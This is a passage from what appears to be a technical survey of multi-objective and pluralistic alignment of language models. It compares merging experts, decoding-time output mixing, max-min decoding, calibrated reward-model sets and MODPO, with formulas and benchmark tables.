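Solving for the coefficients was necessary. Merging the same experts with the preference weights as the coefficients was slightly better than plain merging on two of the question-answering trade-offs and worse on the third. The method also moves the merged model 10% to 50% further from the starting model, by an amount chosen on validation data, and this may account for some of the improvement in the table. All the scores came from reward models and GPT-4.

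Mixed rewards correct for differences in curvature, but they cannot create a middle position that people like. In the earlier example of a policy that one group supports and the other opposes, the equal merge returned to the starting model's noncommittal answers. Training the experts on 70/30 mixtures of the groups' rewards would not change this, because the two mixtures have the same average as the two original rewards. The merged model is therefore the same too, as long as averaging parameters amounts to averaging the answers' scores.

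### Mixture-Trained Merging: keeping the branches compatible

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to training data in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*. They first used plain merging to combine a mathematics expert with a coding expert, both based on Qwen3-4B. As the coding expert's share rose, the score on a mathematics test fell from about 85 to below 50, and no mixture matched both experts.

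The second failure is closer to a conflict of preferences. One expert gave short, direct answers, and the other reasoned at length before answering. The team wanted a merged model that could do either on request. Over much of the range of merging weights, the model behaved like whichever expert had the larger weight, regardless of what the prompt asked for. When each expert's training data included 30% of the other's, the merged model used the mode requested.

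The full method chooses these data mixtures over several rounds:

1. Train one branch per objective from the current reference model. In the first round, each branch uses only its own objective's data.
2. Score merges of the branches with many different coefficients. A search algorithm proposes coefficients that are likely to extend the Pareto front.
3. Make the merge with the best average score the reference model for the next round.
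4. For each objective, find the merge that does best on it without letting the others fall below a set level, and use its coefficients to set that branch's next data mixture.

If the best mathematics specialist found in the first round is a merge of 70% mathematics expert and 30% coding expert, the next mathematics branch trains on mathematics and coding data in the same proportions. This relies on an approximation from earlier work that, when updates are small, merging experts in some proportion gives roughly the same behaviour as training one model on their data in that proportion. Scoring a merge takes much less compute than a training run, so the developer can try many mixtures. Starting each round from one shared model also stops the branches from drifting apart.

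The method had the highest average score on both Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B, ahead of plain merging, sign election and a single model trained on the best mixture found by merging. It needed 70% to 75% of the training budget for separate experts. Kim and colleagues also reused the mixtures and coefficients found for Qwen3-4B on the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. This gave an average score of 37.5, compared with 34.1 for an equal merge. Coding and instruction-following improved, but mathematics fell from 37.0 to 32.0.

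These experts learned skills by imitating example answers, not by preference training, and the prompt indicated which mode to use. Serving two groups who want answers of different lengths to the same prompt is harder, because nothing in the input identifies the group. The third step also chooses the model with the best average score, so if it were applied to groups instead of skills, it would have the faults of averaging described earlier. A developer could replace the average with the max-min rule, because the search already produces a separate score for each objective.

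### What makes an expert survive a merge

Some experts keep what they learned through almost any merge, while others lose it. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measure this by merging an expert with random sets of other experts and testing how well the merged model does the first expert's task. In one experiment, they trained 639 small adapters, each of which corrected Llama-3.2-3B's wrong answer to one factual question. In another, they used 81 existing adapters for Mistral-7B, each of which scored at least 99% on a different task.

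In both experiments, the starting model's existing knowledge was the best predictor of survival. A corrected fact survived more often if the starting model had given the right answer nearly as much probability as its wrong one. Task adapters survived more often if the starting model had already done fairly well on the task. The size of the update was almost unrelated to survival for the factual questions, with a rank correlation of 0.10, but the task adapters that survived worst had clearly larger updates than the rest.

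How well an expert's abilities survive merging also seems to depend more on the expert than on the models it is merged with. Rahamim and colleagues found that the most robust factual adapters had nearly the same accuracy whether they were merged with other robust adapters or with fragile ones.

If preferences behave like facts and tasks, merging favours groups whose preferred responses the starting model already tends to give. A group that prefers responses the model rarely gives would need a larger correction, which would be more likely to disappear in merging. Merging could then disadvantage that group even when every expert has the same coefficient. This is a hypothesis, because the study did not test preferences.

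Rahamim and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experts for tasks on which the starting model does badly. In a demonstration with two weak tasks and two strong ones, this preserved more of the gains on the weak tasks while reducing those on the strong tasks only slightly. Weighting groups this way would resemble the adaptive rule for combining rewards.

### Whether reinforcement learning leaves less conflict

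The training algorithm also affects how well experts merge. In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained experts based on Llama-3.1-8B for mathematics, coding, instruction-following, logic puzzles and ranking. They made one set with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and another with reinforcement learning, then merged the experts in pairs.

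With plain averaging, the instruction-following score fell from 63.9 to 49.2 for the supervised experts and from 90.0 to 84.4 for the reinforcement-learning experts. On logic puzzles, both kinds lost more than half their score. The difference was much clearer with sign election, where the reinforcement-learning experts lost 7% of their score averaged over the five tasks. The paper gives a loss of 19% for the supervised experts, although its scores for the individual tasks imply 23%. The advantage of the reinforcement-learning experts also held with two other reinforcement-learning algorithms and with models of 3 and 24 billion parameters.

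Reinforcement learning changed the parameters far less. The overall size of the mathematics expert's update was 0.78, compared with 6.50 for supervised fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues give three reasons:

- The model learns from its own answers, which are already probable under its current parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers also gave a smaller update, of 2.36.
- Each update depends on how far an answer's reward is from the average. As the answers become consistently good, this difference shrinks and so do the updates.
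- The model learns from bad answers as well as good ones. Removing the bad ones lowered the experts' scores and increased the losses from merging.

It is less clear that the experts' updates conflict less in direction. Ren and colleagues measure conflict by multiplying two experts' changes parameter by parameter and summing the sizes of the negative products. Halving both updates would cut this measure to a quarter without changing their directions. They also found that moving a supervised expert towards its merge with another expert hurt its performance much more than a random change of the same size, while such a move barely affected a reinforcement-learning expert. But the reinforcement-learning experts' updates were several times smaller, so those moves were probably much shorter too.

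The smaller losses from merging are useful to developers whatever their cause, because the experts trained with reinforcement learning were about as good or better before merging. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *ACLArena* that reinforcement learning made smaller updates than supervised fine-tuning when they trained an agent on a series of tasks.

The result may not carry over fully to preferences. All five tasks used by Ren and colleagues have answers that a program can check, so an expert can reach a point where nearly every answer earns full reward and the updates become small. In open-ended writing, rewards usually keep varying between answers. And if two groups reward opposite answers to the same prompt, learning from the model's own answers does not reconcile them. DPO is a separate case because it learns from both good and bad answers, but usually takes them from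 a fixed dataset instead of the model's current output.

### MAPES: from separate data to one repaired model

*MAPES* (Kim and Lee, 2026) combines several of these remedies in one pipeline for four objectives: instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. The data come from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 rated answers on each objective from 1 to 5. The conflicts are therefore between qualities as rated by GPT-4, and the data don't represent the preferences of any group of people.

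The first stage assigns each pair of answers to one objective. For example, if the preferred answer leads by one point on helpfulness and three on honesty, the pair goes to honesty. After balancing, each objective has 5,457 pairs. The second stage trains a separate low-rank adapter for each objective with DPO, giving more weight to pairs with a large gap on that objective and small gaps on the others.

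The third stage merges the adapters. It trims them and elects signs as TIES-Merging does, but averages the surviving changes with unequal weights. For each objective, Kim and Lee use 128 pairs to estimate which direction each parameter of the starting model should move to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. A change that agrees strongly with its own objective's direction gets up to twice the weight of one that does not.

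In the opening example, the values kept were +0.30 and +0.10, and their plain average was +0.20. The new weights can move the result only between about +0.17 and +0.23. The value with the opposite sign, −0.25, is still excluded, however important it is to its own objective.

In the last stage, which they call harmonization, Kim and Lee train the merged model for one more pass through the data. The loss is DPO plus a penalty for departing from the experts' combined predictions, which come from averaging the experts' scores for each possible next token.

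Kim and Lee justify handling each parameter separately by reporting that the four objectives' preferred directions disagree in sign on about 71% of the parameters they checked. A parameter counts as a disagreement if even one of the four differs, so random signs would disagree more often, on 87.5% of parameters. Taken as a whole, every pair of directions was positively aligned, with cosine similarities from 0.39 to 0.61 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). A small step could therefore improve all four objectives at once, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that the sign disagreement does not show that improving one must harm another. Groups with opposed views could have directions that point away from each other.

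On Qwen2.5-7B, the averages over five benchmarks were:

| Model | Average | Instruction-following test (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 41.18 | 39.74 |
| DPO | 42.28 | 39.25 |
| MODPO, a version of DPO for several objectives | 42.65 | 40.48 |
| Plain average of the four experts | 46.36 | 34.94 |
| MAPES | 49.02 | 39.93 |

The plain average beat both forms of DPO overall but lost nearly five points on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions. Instruction-following also fell after plain averaging on two of the other three models tested. When Kim and Lee raised the instruction-following expert's share on Qwen2.5-7B from 25% to 40%, the IFEval score fell further, to 32.90, so the merging coefficients did not work as preference weights in this case.

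MAPES had the highest average score on all four models, beating plain averaging by 1.7 to 4.2 points. It took 15% to 19% more computing time than ordinary DPO. Plain averaging used only three quarters of the training steps, because it had no training after the merge.

### How much the merging rule contributes

The ablations, in which Kim and Lee remove or replace one part of the pipeline at a time, show that most of the recovery comes from the last stage:

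| Version of MAPES on Qwen2.5-7B | Average |
|---|---|
| Merge only, no further training | 35.70 |
| Merge, then DPO alone | 46.39 |
| Merge, then DPO and the penalty (full method) | 49.02 |
| Full method with the TIES-Merging rule | 47.29 |
| Full method with the experts' updates added and scaled | 46.36 |
| Full method with random preference directions | 44.68 |
| Full method with one expert instead of four | 46.04 |

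Immediately after merging, the model scored lower than before any preference training and more than ten points lower than the plain average of the same experts. It won almost none of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, and scored 19.96 on IFEval. Ordinary DPO then brought the model to 46.39, recovering 10.7 of the 13.3 points between the bare merge and the full method. The plain average scored almost exactly the same with no further training.

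The merging rule still seems to make some difference. With the same training afterwards, the preference-aware rule beat the TIES-Merging rule by 1.7 points and simple addition by 2.7. Random directions did worse than equal weighting, so the estimated directions are probably informative. Replacing four experts with one lowered the score by three points, which is some evidence for training the objectives separately. But Kim and Lee left out the most useful comparison, which was to apply the last stage to the plain average. Before that stage, the plain average was much better than their own merge.

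The penalty adds the last 2.6 points. Kim and Lee describe the gain as mainly in honesty, but the 3.3-point rise in that score amounts to only about two questions on a 61-question test. Arena-Hard and IFEval account for nearly 90% of the increase in the overall average. The IFEval gain looks fragile, since the score was 34.01 without the penalty, 31.42 with half the chosen penalty and 39.93 with the full penalty.

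Some of the benchmark results also call for caution. The training data contain 576 of the 817 questions in the truthfulness test, although MAPES scored about the same on the remaining 241. The pipeline did not train for harmlessness, yet it raised the score on one small harmlessness test from 33% to 72%. On a second test, the score rose only from 41% to 44%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

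### Further training as the place where conflicts are settled

A merged model can be a good starting point for training even when it performs poorly itself. Yadav and colleagues merged models for seven language tasks and fine-tuned the result on an eighth. Compared with fine-tuning the original model, this raised accuracy from 66.4% to 80.1% on one task and from 81.8% to 88.0% on another, but lowered it slightly on a third. The averaged reward models in the previous section also became useful only after a little further training.

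When the merged experts represent different groups of people, this repair has two drawbacks. DPO after the merge needs comparisons, and if the developer pools everyone's, the model again has to fit one score to people who disagree. The balance of that dataset can then matter more than the merging coefficients, and a small group could lose the preferences its expert had preserved. The developer also can no longer change the trade-off without more training. Bone Soups still allows such changes, whereas MAPES produces one fixed model, and a different balance would probably require another round of repair.

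Several AI companies now combine expert models mainly through training. Wang and colleagues describe how the developers of DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 use several as teachers. The model being trained writes an answer, a teacher gives its own probabilities for each token, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's. Merging can still come first. The documentation for Rio 3.5 Open, a model released by the city government of Rio de Janeiro, describes merging two existing models and then training the result with a stronger teacher.

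When the teachers are experts in different skills, the developer can use the mathematics expert to teach mathematics and the coding expert to teach coding. Experts for two groups would both be relevant to the same prompt, so the developer would have to choose one or decide how to weight them. The penalty in MAPES weights the experts equally by averaging their next-token scores, so its repair stage already relies on a form of output mixing.

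## Combining several models' outputs at generation time

Averaging two experts' parameters works best when it has the same effect as averaging their scores for the next token, and it becomes less accurate as the experts become more different. Output mixing averages the scores directly, and the developer can change the preference weights for each user or prompt without building a new model.

### Multi-objective decoding

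Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, derived a simple mixing rule from the formula for the best policy under RLHF. If expert i has fully learned the reward rᵢ, its probability for a response y is

πᵢ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(rᵢ(x, y) / β) / Zᵢ(x)

Raising each expert's probability to the power of its preference weight and multiplying the results gives, for two experts,

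π₁(y | x)^w₁ · π₂(y | x)^w₂ = π₀(y | x) · exp((w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y)) / β) / (Z₁(x)^w₁ · Z₂(x)^w₂)

The reference probability π₀ appears only once on the right because the preference weights sum to one. The Z terms depend only on the prompt, so they cancel when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The result is the policy that RLHF would have produced from the weighted sum of the two rewards. A weighted geometric mean of the experts can therefore replace a new training run, and computing it requires neither the reward models nor the reference model.

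The derivation assumes that both experts started from the same reference model and trained with the same β. If the first used a β of 0.1 and the second 0.2, equal preference weights would give the first reward twice the influence of the second. The experts must also be close to the best policies for their rewards. Shi and colleagues prove that the loss grows at most in proportion to the largest error in any response's log-probability. These errors can add up over tokens, so the guarantee is weaker for long answers.

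### Two ways to average the same experts

Suppose two groups' experts choose among three responses:

| | Group A's favourite | Group B's favourite | Acceptable to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's expert | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Group B's expert | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| One expert chosen at random | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.09 |
| Geometric mean | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The geometric mean of 0.90 and 0.01 is about 0.095, slightly more than the 0.09 that both experts give the third response. After rescaling, the three responses are almost equally likely, and the third, which neither group rejects, rises from 9% to 32%.

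Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* that the geometric mean minimises the weighted average of KL(mixture ‖ expert), which is large when the mixture often gives a response that some expert considers very unlikely. They also show that choosing an expert at random minimises the weighted average of KL(expert ‖ mixture), which is large when the mixture leaves out a response that some expert often gives. The geometric mean therefore suits a developer who wants one answer that everyone can accept, while random choice suits distributional pluralism. For example, if 60% of people belong to group A and the developer picks A's expert 60% of the time, each group's views appear in proportion to its size.

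Even so, the geometric mean is a weak form of compromise here, because one group's expert would almost never give two in three of the resulting answers. The algorithm that Shi and colleagues use also takes the highest-scoring option at each step instead of sampling. If each response were a single token, it would never pick the third one, which scores 0.090 while each group's favourite scores 0.095. If each expert had instead given its own group's favourite a probability of 0.89 and the third response 0.10, the algorithm would always pick the third.

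Very small probabilities also have a large influence. If each expert gave the other group's favourite a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, and the third response 0.0999, the geometric mean would give the third response 0.84. One expert can therefore nearly rule out a response by giving it a very small probability, and a model's estimates for very unlikely responses are probably among its least reliable.

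### Where mixing token by token goes wrong

The derivation applies to whole responses, but there are too many possible responses to score them all. Shi and colleagues therefore combine the experts' probabilities for the next token, choose a token, and repeat. This is an approximation, because a token that is likely under both experts may lead to text that is likely under only one.

Suppose both experts open with "I think" 60% of the time and "Opinions differ" 40% of the time. After "I think", A's expert supports a policy with probability 0.99 and B's opposes it with probability 0.99. After "Opinions differ", both write the same sentence. The geometric mean over whole responses gives "Opinions differ" 77% of the time, because the experts disagree on what follows "I think". The token-by-token version gives it only 40% of the time, because it chooses the opening without accounting for that later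 disagreement.

Chan and colleagues showed the problem with GPT-2 by multiplying its predictions for two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying token by token gave too much probability to bland endings such as "a great guy", whose individual words are plausible after either prompt. Multiplying the probabilities of whole completions favoured "Carl Sagan". Across 200 completions, the whole-completion scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the model's scores for a prompt asking for someone who was both a physicist and an author, compared with 0.090 for the token-by-token scores.

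Their remedy is sequential Monte Carlo, which develops many partial texts in parallel. It extends each text, reweights it to correct for the approximation, and from time to time drops texts with little weight and duplicates those with more. The result approaches the true mixture as the number of texts grows, but more texts require more computation. Choosing an expert at random avoids the problem. The system can pick one expert at the start of each response to write the whole answer, so only one model has to run.

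### How well multi-objective decoding works

In tests with LLaMA2-7B, Shi and colleagues generally got better trade-offs from multi-objective decoding than from parameter merging. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, the overall reward was 12.8% higher. Models retrained for each set of weights did better than multi-objective decoding when harmlessness and humour conflicted.

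Output mixing can also combine models of different sizes, as long as they divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the mixture scored 45.1 on coding and 44 on mathematics, compared with 41.7 and 33 for the coding model alone. With roughly equal weights, the mixture's coding score fell to 22.0, lower than any of the three models scored alone. The derivation doesn't strictly cover this case, because the models had no common reference model.

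The preference weights can be negative, provided they sum to one. With a weight of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, the mixture gave an enthusiastic answer to a question about arson, while parameter merging with the same weights just repeated one word. Anyone who controls the weights can therefore use a harmlessness expert to make the system more harmful.

### Merge and Guide

The team behind Bone Soups later combined merging with control over the output. In the system that Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Merge and Guide*, a Bone Soups model writes the answer with help from value models. A value model reads the text so far and predicts, for every possible next token, the reward that the finished answer will get. The system picks the token with the highest value of

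π(token) · exp(γ · V(token))

where π is the writing model's probability, V is the predicted reward and γ sets the strength of the guidance.

Each objective has its own value model. The developer can run all of them and average their predictions by preference weight, or average their parameters in the same proportions and run a single merged value model. The hypervolumes below are not on the same scale as the earlier ones for Bone Soups:

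| Method | Helpful and harmless | Helpful and humorous | Summaries: faithful and generally preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain parameter merging | 6.05 | 8.54 | 2.05 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 6.22 | 8.22 | 2.02 |
| Bone Soups without guidance | 6.87 | 9.46 | 2.56 |
| Bone Soups with separate value models | 7.18 | 10.95 | 2.58 |
| Bone Soups with one merged value model | 7.04 | 10.09 | 2.50 |

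Merging the value models reduced the hypervolume by 1.9% for helpfulness and harmlessness, the result Xie and colleagues emphasise, and by about 8% for helpfulness and humour. On summaries, guidance from the merged value model did slightly worse than no guidance.

The paper also tests guidance that needs no separately trained value models. The predicted reward is the log of the ratio of an expert's probability for a token to the reference model's. With this guidance, a merged expert did slightly better than separate experts on all three trade-offs.

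Multi-objective decoding also looks less impressive in the table than in the original tests. It beat plain parameter merging by about 3% on one trade-off and lost on the other two. Improving the experts' training, as Bone Soups does, made much more difference than averaging outputs instead of parameters.

### What each method costs

Most of the computing cost comes from forward passes, the runs of a network that produce a prediction for the next token:

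| Method | Passes per token, n objectives | Passes per token, five objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Merged parameters | 1 | 1 |
| Multi-objective decoding | n | 5 |
| Guidance from separate value models | n + 1 | 6 |
| Guidance from one merged value model | 2 | 2 |
| Guidance from separate experts and the reference model | 2n + 1 | 11 |
| Guidance from one merged expert and the reference model | 3 | 3 |

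Training each value model took another 22 GPU-hours on average. Storing the experts as low-rank adapters saves memory, but it doesn't reduce the number of passes.

Each merged model fits only one set of preference weights, so users who want different trade-offs need different merged models. Multi-objective decoding can serve all of these users with the same expert models.

### Protecting the worst-served objective

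These methods all require someone to choose the preference weights. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, instead apply the max-min rule while the model writes. At each step, their method looks for the policy that solves

maximise over π the minimum over w of λ · (w₁V₁(π) + … + wₙVₙ(π)) − KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here Vᵢ(π) is the predicted reward on objective i if π chooses the next block of text and the reference model writes the rest. A larger λ makes the rewards count for more relative to staying close to the reference model. For any fixed weights, the best π has the same exponential form as in RLHF, so the algorithm only has to find the worst-case weights. This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one.

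In practice, the algorithm approximates the solution by repeating four steps:

1. The reference model writes several candidates for the next block, for example 16 candidates of 16 tokens each.
2. A value model for each objective scores every candidate.
3. Starting from equal weights, the algorithm shifts weight towards the objective that the candidates serve worst.
4. It adds the candidate with the highest weighted score to the answer.

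Son and colleagues tested this on helpfulness and harmlessness with a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma. An answer won if the lower of its two scores was higher than the original model's lower score. With GPT-4o as judge, the max-min rule won 59.1% of comparisons. The same procedure with fixed equal weights won 57.6%, a difference small enough to be chance, and a model trained on equally weighted rewards won 54.6%. The gains were larger when reward models scored the answers. In a test with five objectives, fixed equal weights raised the other scores at the expense of safety, while the max-min rule improved safety. With up to ten objectives, the max-min rule still beat equal weights, but both did worse as objectives were added.

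Because the rule applies within each answer, an especially safe reply to one prompt cannot make up for a dangerous reply to another. The rule also has the usual max-min weakness of comparing scores with arbitrary zero points. If the harmlessness model gives lower scores than the helpfulness model, harmlessness will get most of the weight even when the answer is already safe.

The method took 3.28 seconds to generate 100 tokens, about ten times as long as the original model. It took 3.14 seconds with fixed weights, so most of the time goes to generating and scoring the candidates. Son and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the method's answers. This model ran at the original speed and won 57.9% of comparisons, but training had fixed the compromise between preferences in its parameters.

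### Keeping the disagreement in a set of reward models

Another approach represents the disagreement with several reward models instead of resolving it. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025), each reward model has a share α, and the shares sum to one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the reward models that score the first higher have a total share equal to the fraction of people who prefer it. If 70% of people prefer A to B, reward models with a total share of 70% should score A higher. Only the order of the scores matters. The method needs the split of votes on each pair, but not the voters' identities or groups.

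A set of reward models is ε-calibrated if the average squared gap between the share of models and the share of people preferring a given response is at most ε. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many people there are. In a simple version of the argument, k people are drawn at random and their preferences are used as the set. For a pair on which a share p of the population prefers the first response, the squared gap averages p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one choice of k people must do as well as the average, so a set that meets this bound exists. With 25 people, the bound is 0.01, or a typical gap of 10 percentage points.

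In practice, nobody has people's complete preferences to draw from. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general (unless P = NP), even for a single prompt with exact vote shares. They therefore build an approximate set one reward model at a time. They train each new model to correct the earlier ones' errors, then readjust the models' shares.

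They built sets of up to eight reward models from Llama-3-8B on four datasets, one of which used scores from other models instead of human votes. The baseline was the best possible result for a single reward model that always favours the majority's choice. Such a model has a squared error of 0.0625 on a pair that divides people 75 to 25. Sets of only two to four reward models beat this baseline on new prompts, and the gains levelled off at around six. The baseline is easy to beat in one respect, because even a single Bradley-Terry model can predict a 75% preference. But a policy trained on that model would still learn from one ranking, whereas each reward model in a set can be used to train a policy that reflects a different view.

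The reward models in a set may not correspond to real groups. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. People split evenly on every pair, and nobody ranks B first. They would split just as evenly if half ranked the responses B, A, C and half C, A, B, but then half the population would rank B first. A perfectly calibrated set can therefore lead the system to give B half the time when nobody would choose it first. Halpern and colleagues note that pairwise data cannot rule this out.

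They also prove that one can remove reward models with extreme views while limiting the damage to calibration. A model counts as extreme if it disagrees with the population much more often than necessary, whether or not its views are harmful. If 20% of people take the opposite side from everyone else on every pair, their reward model disagrees with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time, compared with 20% for the majority's model. Under some thresholds that the theorem allows, the whole minority would count as an outlier.

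### Systems that present several views

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, represent different views with small models that advise a larger one. They fine-tuned six copies of Mistral-7B on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media. When a user asks a question, each of these community models writes a comment, and the main model uses the comments in one of three ways:

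- For Overton pluralism, it summarises all of them in one answer.
- For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects a perspective the user has named, and bases its answer on that comment.
- For distributional pluralism, it calculates the probability of each possible answer after reading each comment separately. The system then averages these probabilities, weighting each community by its share of the population.

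The third way uses the ordinary average from the three-response example, which preserves the communities' shares. The main model can be a commercial one with hidden parameters, although the third way requires access to its token probabilities. A developer can add a model for another community without retraining the rest. Later work such as *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) has used the system as a baseline.

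The system has to run six extra models for each question, and averaging the answer probabilities also requires six runs of the main model. A model trained on a community's news and posts may misrepresent what its members would say about a particular question. The main model can also soften or omit a view when it writes the summary.

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train a single model to present several views without consulting others. Their data consist of everyday moral situations, each with at least five perspectives. A language model originally generated the perspectives, and people reviewed them. The trained model lists the perspectives it considers relevant and then summarises them for the user. GRPO rewards it mainly for two things:

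- Coverage is the share of the reference perspectives that match something on the model's list. Each item on the list can match only one reference, so a vague statement cannot count several times.
- Uniqueness is the number of distinct perspectives on the list divided by its length.

The reward weights coverage five times as heavily as uniqueness. Without the uniqueness reward, a 3-billion-parameter model kept raising its coverage by writing longer answers. With equal weights, nearly all its perspectives were distinct, but its coverage score on the five-perspective test fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

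On held-out situations, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged a coverage score of 47.2. Modular Pluralism and GPT-5.4, which had instructions to give several views, both scored 39.2. The test situations came from the same dataset as the training data, which favours the trained model. On a benchmark of social and political questions from other sources, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher, at 0.441 against the trained model's 0.428. Coverage also counts every perspective equally, so a model gets the same reward for including a view held by 2% of people as one held by 60%.

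### When a user needs one decision

One objection to these systems is that someone who has to make a decision needs an answer, and a list of views still leaves them to choose. Fu and colleagues argue that such lists help users and policymakers choose the perspective closest to their own values. But their experiments measure coverage and GPT-5.4's ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, not whether people made better decisions or were happier with them.

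The objection is weakest when the user is making the decision. In the earlier car-free streets example, a resident deciding how to vote may not know which considerations matter most to them, and a list with reasons could help them find out. They can then ask for an answer based on their own priorities. Halpern and colleagues describe using their reward models this way, with the system selecting the policy that best matches the user's stated preference.

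A city council has to adopt one policy for everyone, so a list of views cannot settle its decision. The list could still be useful before a vote, especially if it included how many residents held each view. A pairwise calibrated set contains estimates of how people divide between any two options, whereas the coverage reward ignores how many people hold each view. Halpern and colleagues also suggest condensing the views into a single consensus statement, but whoever writes it has to decide how much weight to give each view.

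The objection is decisive for a model that moderates the city's online forum. The model has to remove a post or leave it up, and presenting both sides alongside the post still leaves it up. Sampling from a set of policies would reflect the public's disagreement over many cases, but two people could post the same words and be treated differently. A developer who finds that unacceptable has to choose a rule such as averaging or max-min and accept the losses that come with it.

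## Training for a chosen trade-off, and how close merging comes to it

A developer who has settled on a trade-off can train a model for it directly. Merging and output mixing avoid the cost of that training, so their value depends on how high the cost is and how much better the directly trained models are. Direct training has become much cheaper since 2023. Some methods replace reinforcement learning with a simpler loss, and others train a single model that takes the preference weights as input.

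### MODPO: a loss for one stated trade-off

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extended DPO from one objective to a weighted sum of several. They call the method multi-objective direct preference optimization, or MODPO. Suppose the objectives are helpfulness and harmlessness. People's comparisons on helpfulness serve as the training pairs, and a reward model r₂, trained beforehand, supplies scores for harmlessness. If w is the preference weight on helpfulness, the best policy for the weighted sum satisfies

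w · r₁(x, y) + (1 − w) · r₂(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Zhou and colleagues solve this for r₁, the reward behind the helpfulness comparisons, and put the result into the Bradley-Terry loss. As in DPO, Z(x) cancels, which leaves

−log σ( (1/w) · [βd − (1 − w)m] )

d = log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]

m = r₂(x, y⁺) − r₂(x, y⁻)

Here y⁺ is the response that people found more helpful, and d is the amount by which training has raised y⁺ relative to the other response. The margin m is how much more harmless y⁺ is than the other response, so it is negative if y⁺ is more harmful. When w = 1, the margin drops out and the loss is ordinary DPO.

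Suppose 73% of judges find the first response more helpful, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, and the harmlessness model scores that response 1 point lower than the second. The loss is then lowest at βd = w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1. With w = 0.8, βd is 0.6 and training favours the more helpful response. With w = 0.5, βd is 0 and training leaves the relative probability of the two responses unchanged from the reference model. With w = 0.2, βd is −0.6 and training favours the less helpful response, even though most of the labels for this pair favour the other one.

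The loss uses only the differences between harmlessness scores, so adding a constant to every score has no effect. But doubling every score has much the same effect as giving harmlessness more weight.

A developer could instead pool both sets of comparisons and weight each set's DPO loss, which is simpler but produces a different compromise. Suppose the helpfulness gap is 1 and the harmlessness gap is −4, so that 73% of judges find the first response more helpful and only 2% find it more harmless. With equal weights, MODPO's target is the average gap, −1.5. Pooling averages the percentages to about 37%, which corresponds to a gap of only −0.51. A very strong preference on one objective therefore counts for much less when the data are pooled.

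Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. In a controlled version, they used two existing reward models both to label the training pairs and to score the results. MODPO gave a better front than merging two DPO experts or pooling with weighted losses, and one at least as good as that of reinforcement learning on the weighted reward.

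Training one MODPO model took 4.0 GPU-hours, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. On a second task, answering questions at length, MODPO took 9.4 GPU-hours and reinforcement learning took 34.0. The developer can reuse the harmlessness model for every trade-off but has to train a new policy for each. Six trade-offs on the first task therefore take about 24 GPU-hours, whereas merging requires training only the two experts.

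The same loss would work for two groups, using comparisons from one and a reward model fitted to the other. It would train the policy to maximise the weighted average of their rewards, so it would have the drawbacks of averaging described earlier.

### Putting the trade-off in the model's input

One model can cover all trade-offs without repeated training runs if it learns to respond to preference weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* describes how Rewards-in-Context does this by imitation. The developer writes each training response's scores into its prompt and fine-tunes the model to produce that response. Later, the system converts a user's preference weights into target scores and puts those in the prompt. The conversion requires knowing each reward's range in advance, and a user may ask for a combination of scores that no training response had.

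Panacea builds the preference weights into the low-rank adapter. The adapter's correction to a layer is a sum of simple parts, each with its own multiplier. Panacea sets some of these multipliers to the preference weights, then trains the adapter on many different sets of weights. The model's parameters therefore move in a straight line as the weights change, as they do in merging. But Panacea trains the models all along that line, whereas merging trains only those at the ends.

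*Which Preferences to Train On?* proposes MAESTRO, a method that states the chosen trade-off in plain language. The prompt begins with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each objective. Reinforcement learning then rewards the answer by the sum of its scores on the objectives, weighted by those percentages. Asked which animals one can hunt for fun, a trained model listed some when all the weight was on helpfulness and refused when all the weight was on harmlessness. With equal weights, it compromised by giving a list and advising the user to check local laws and get a licence.

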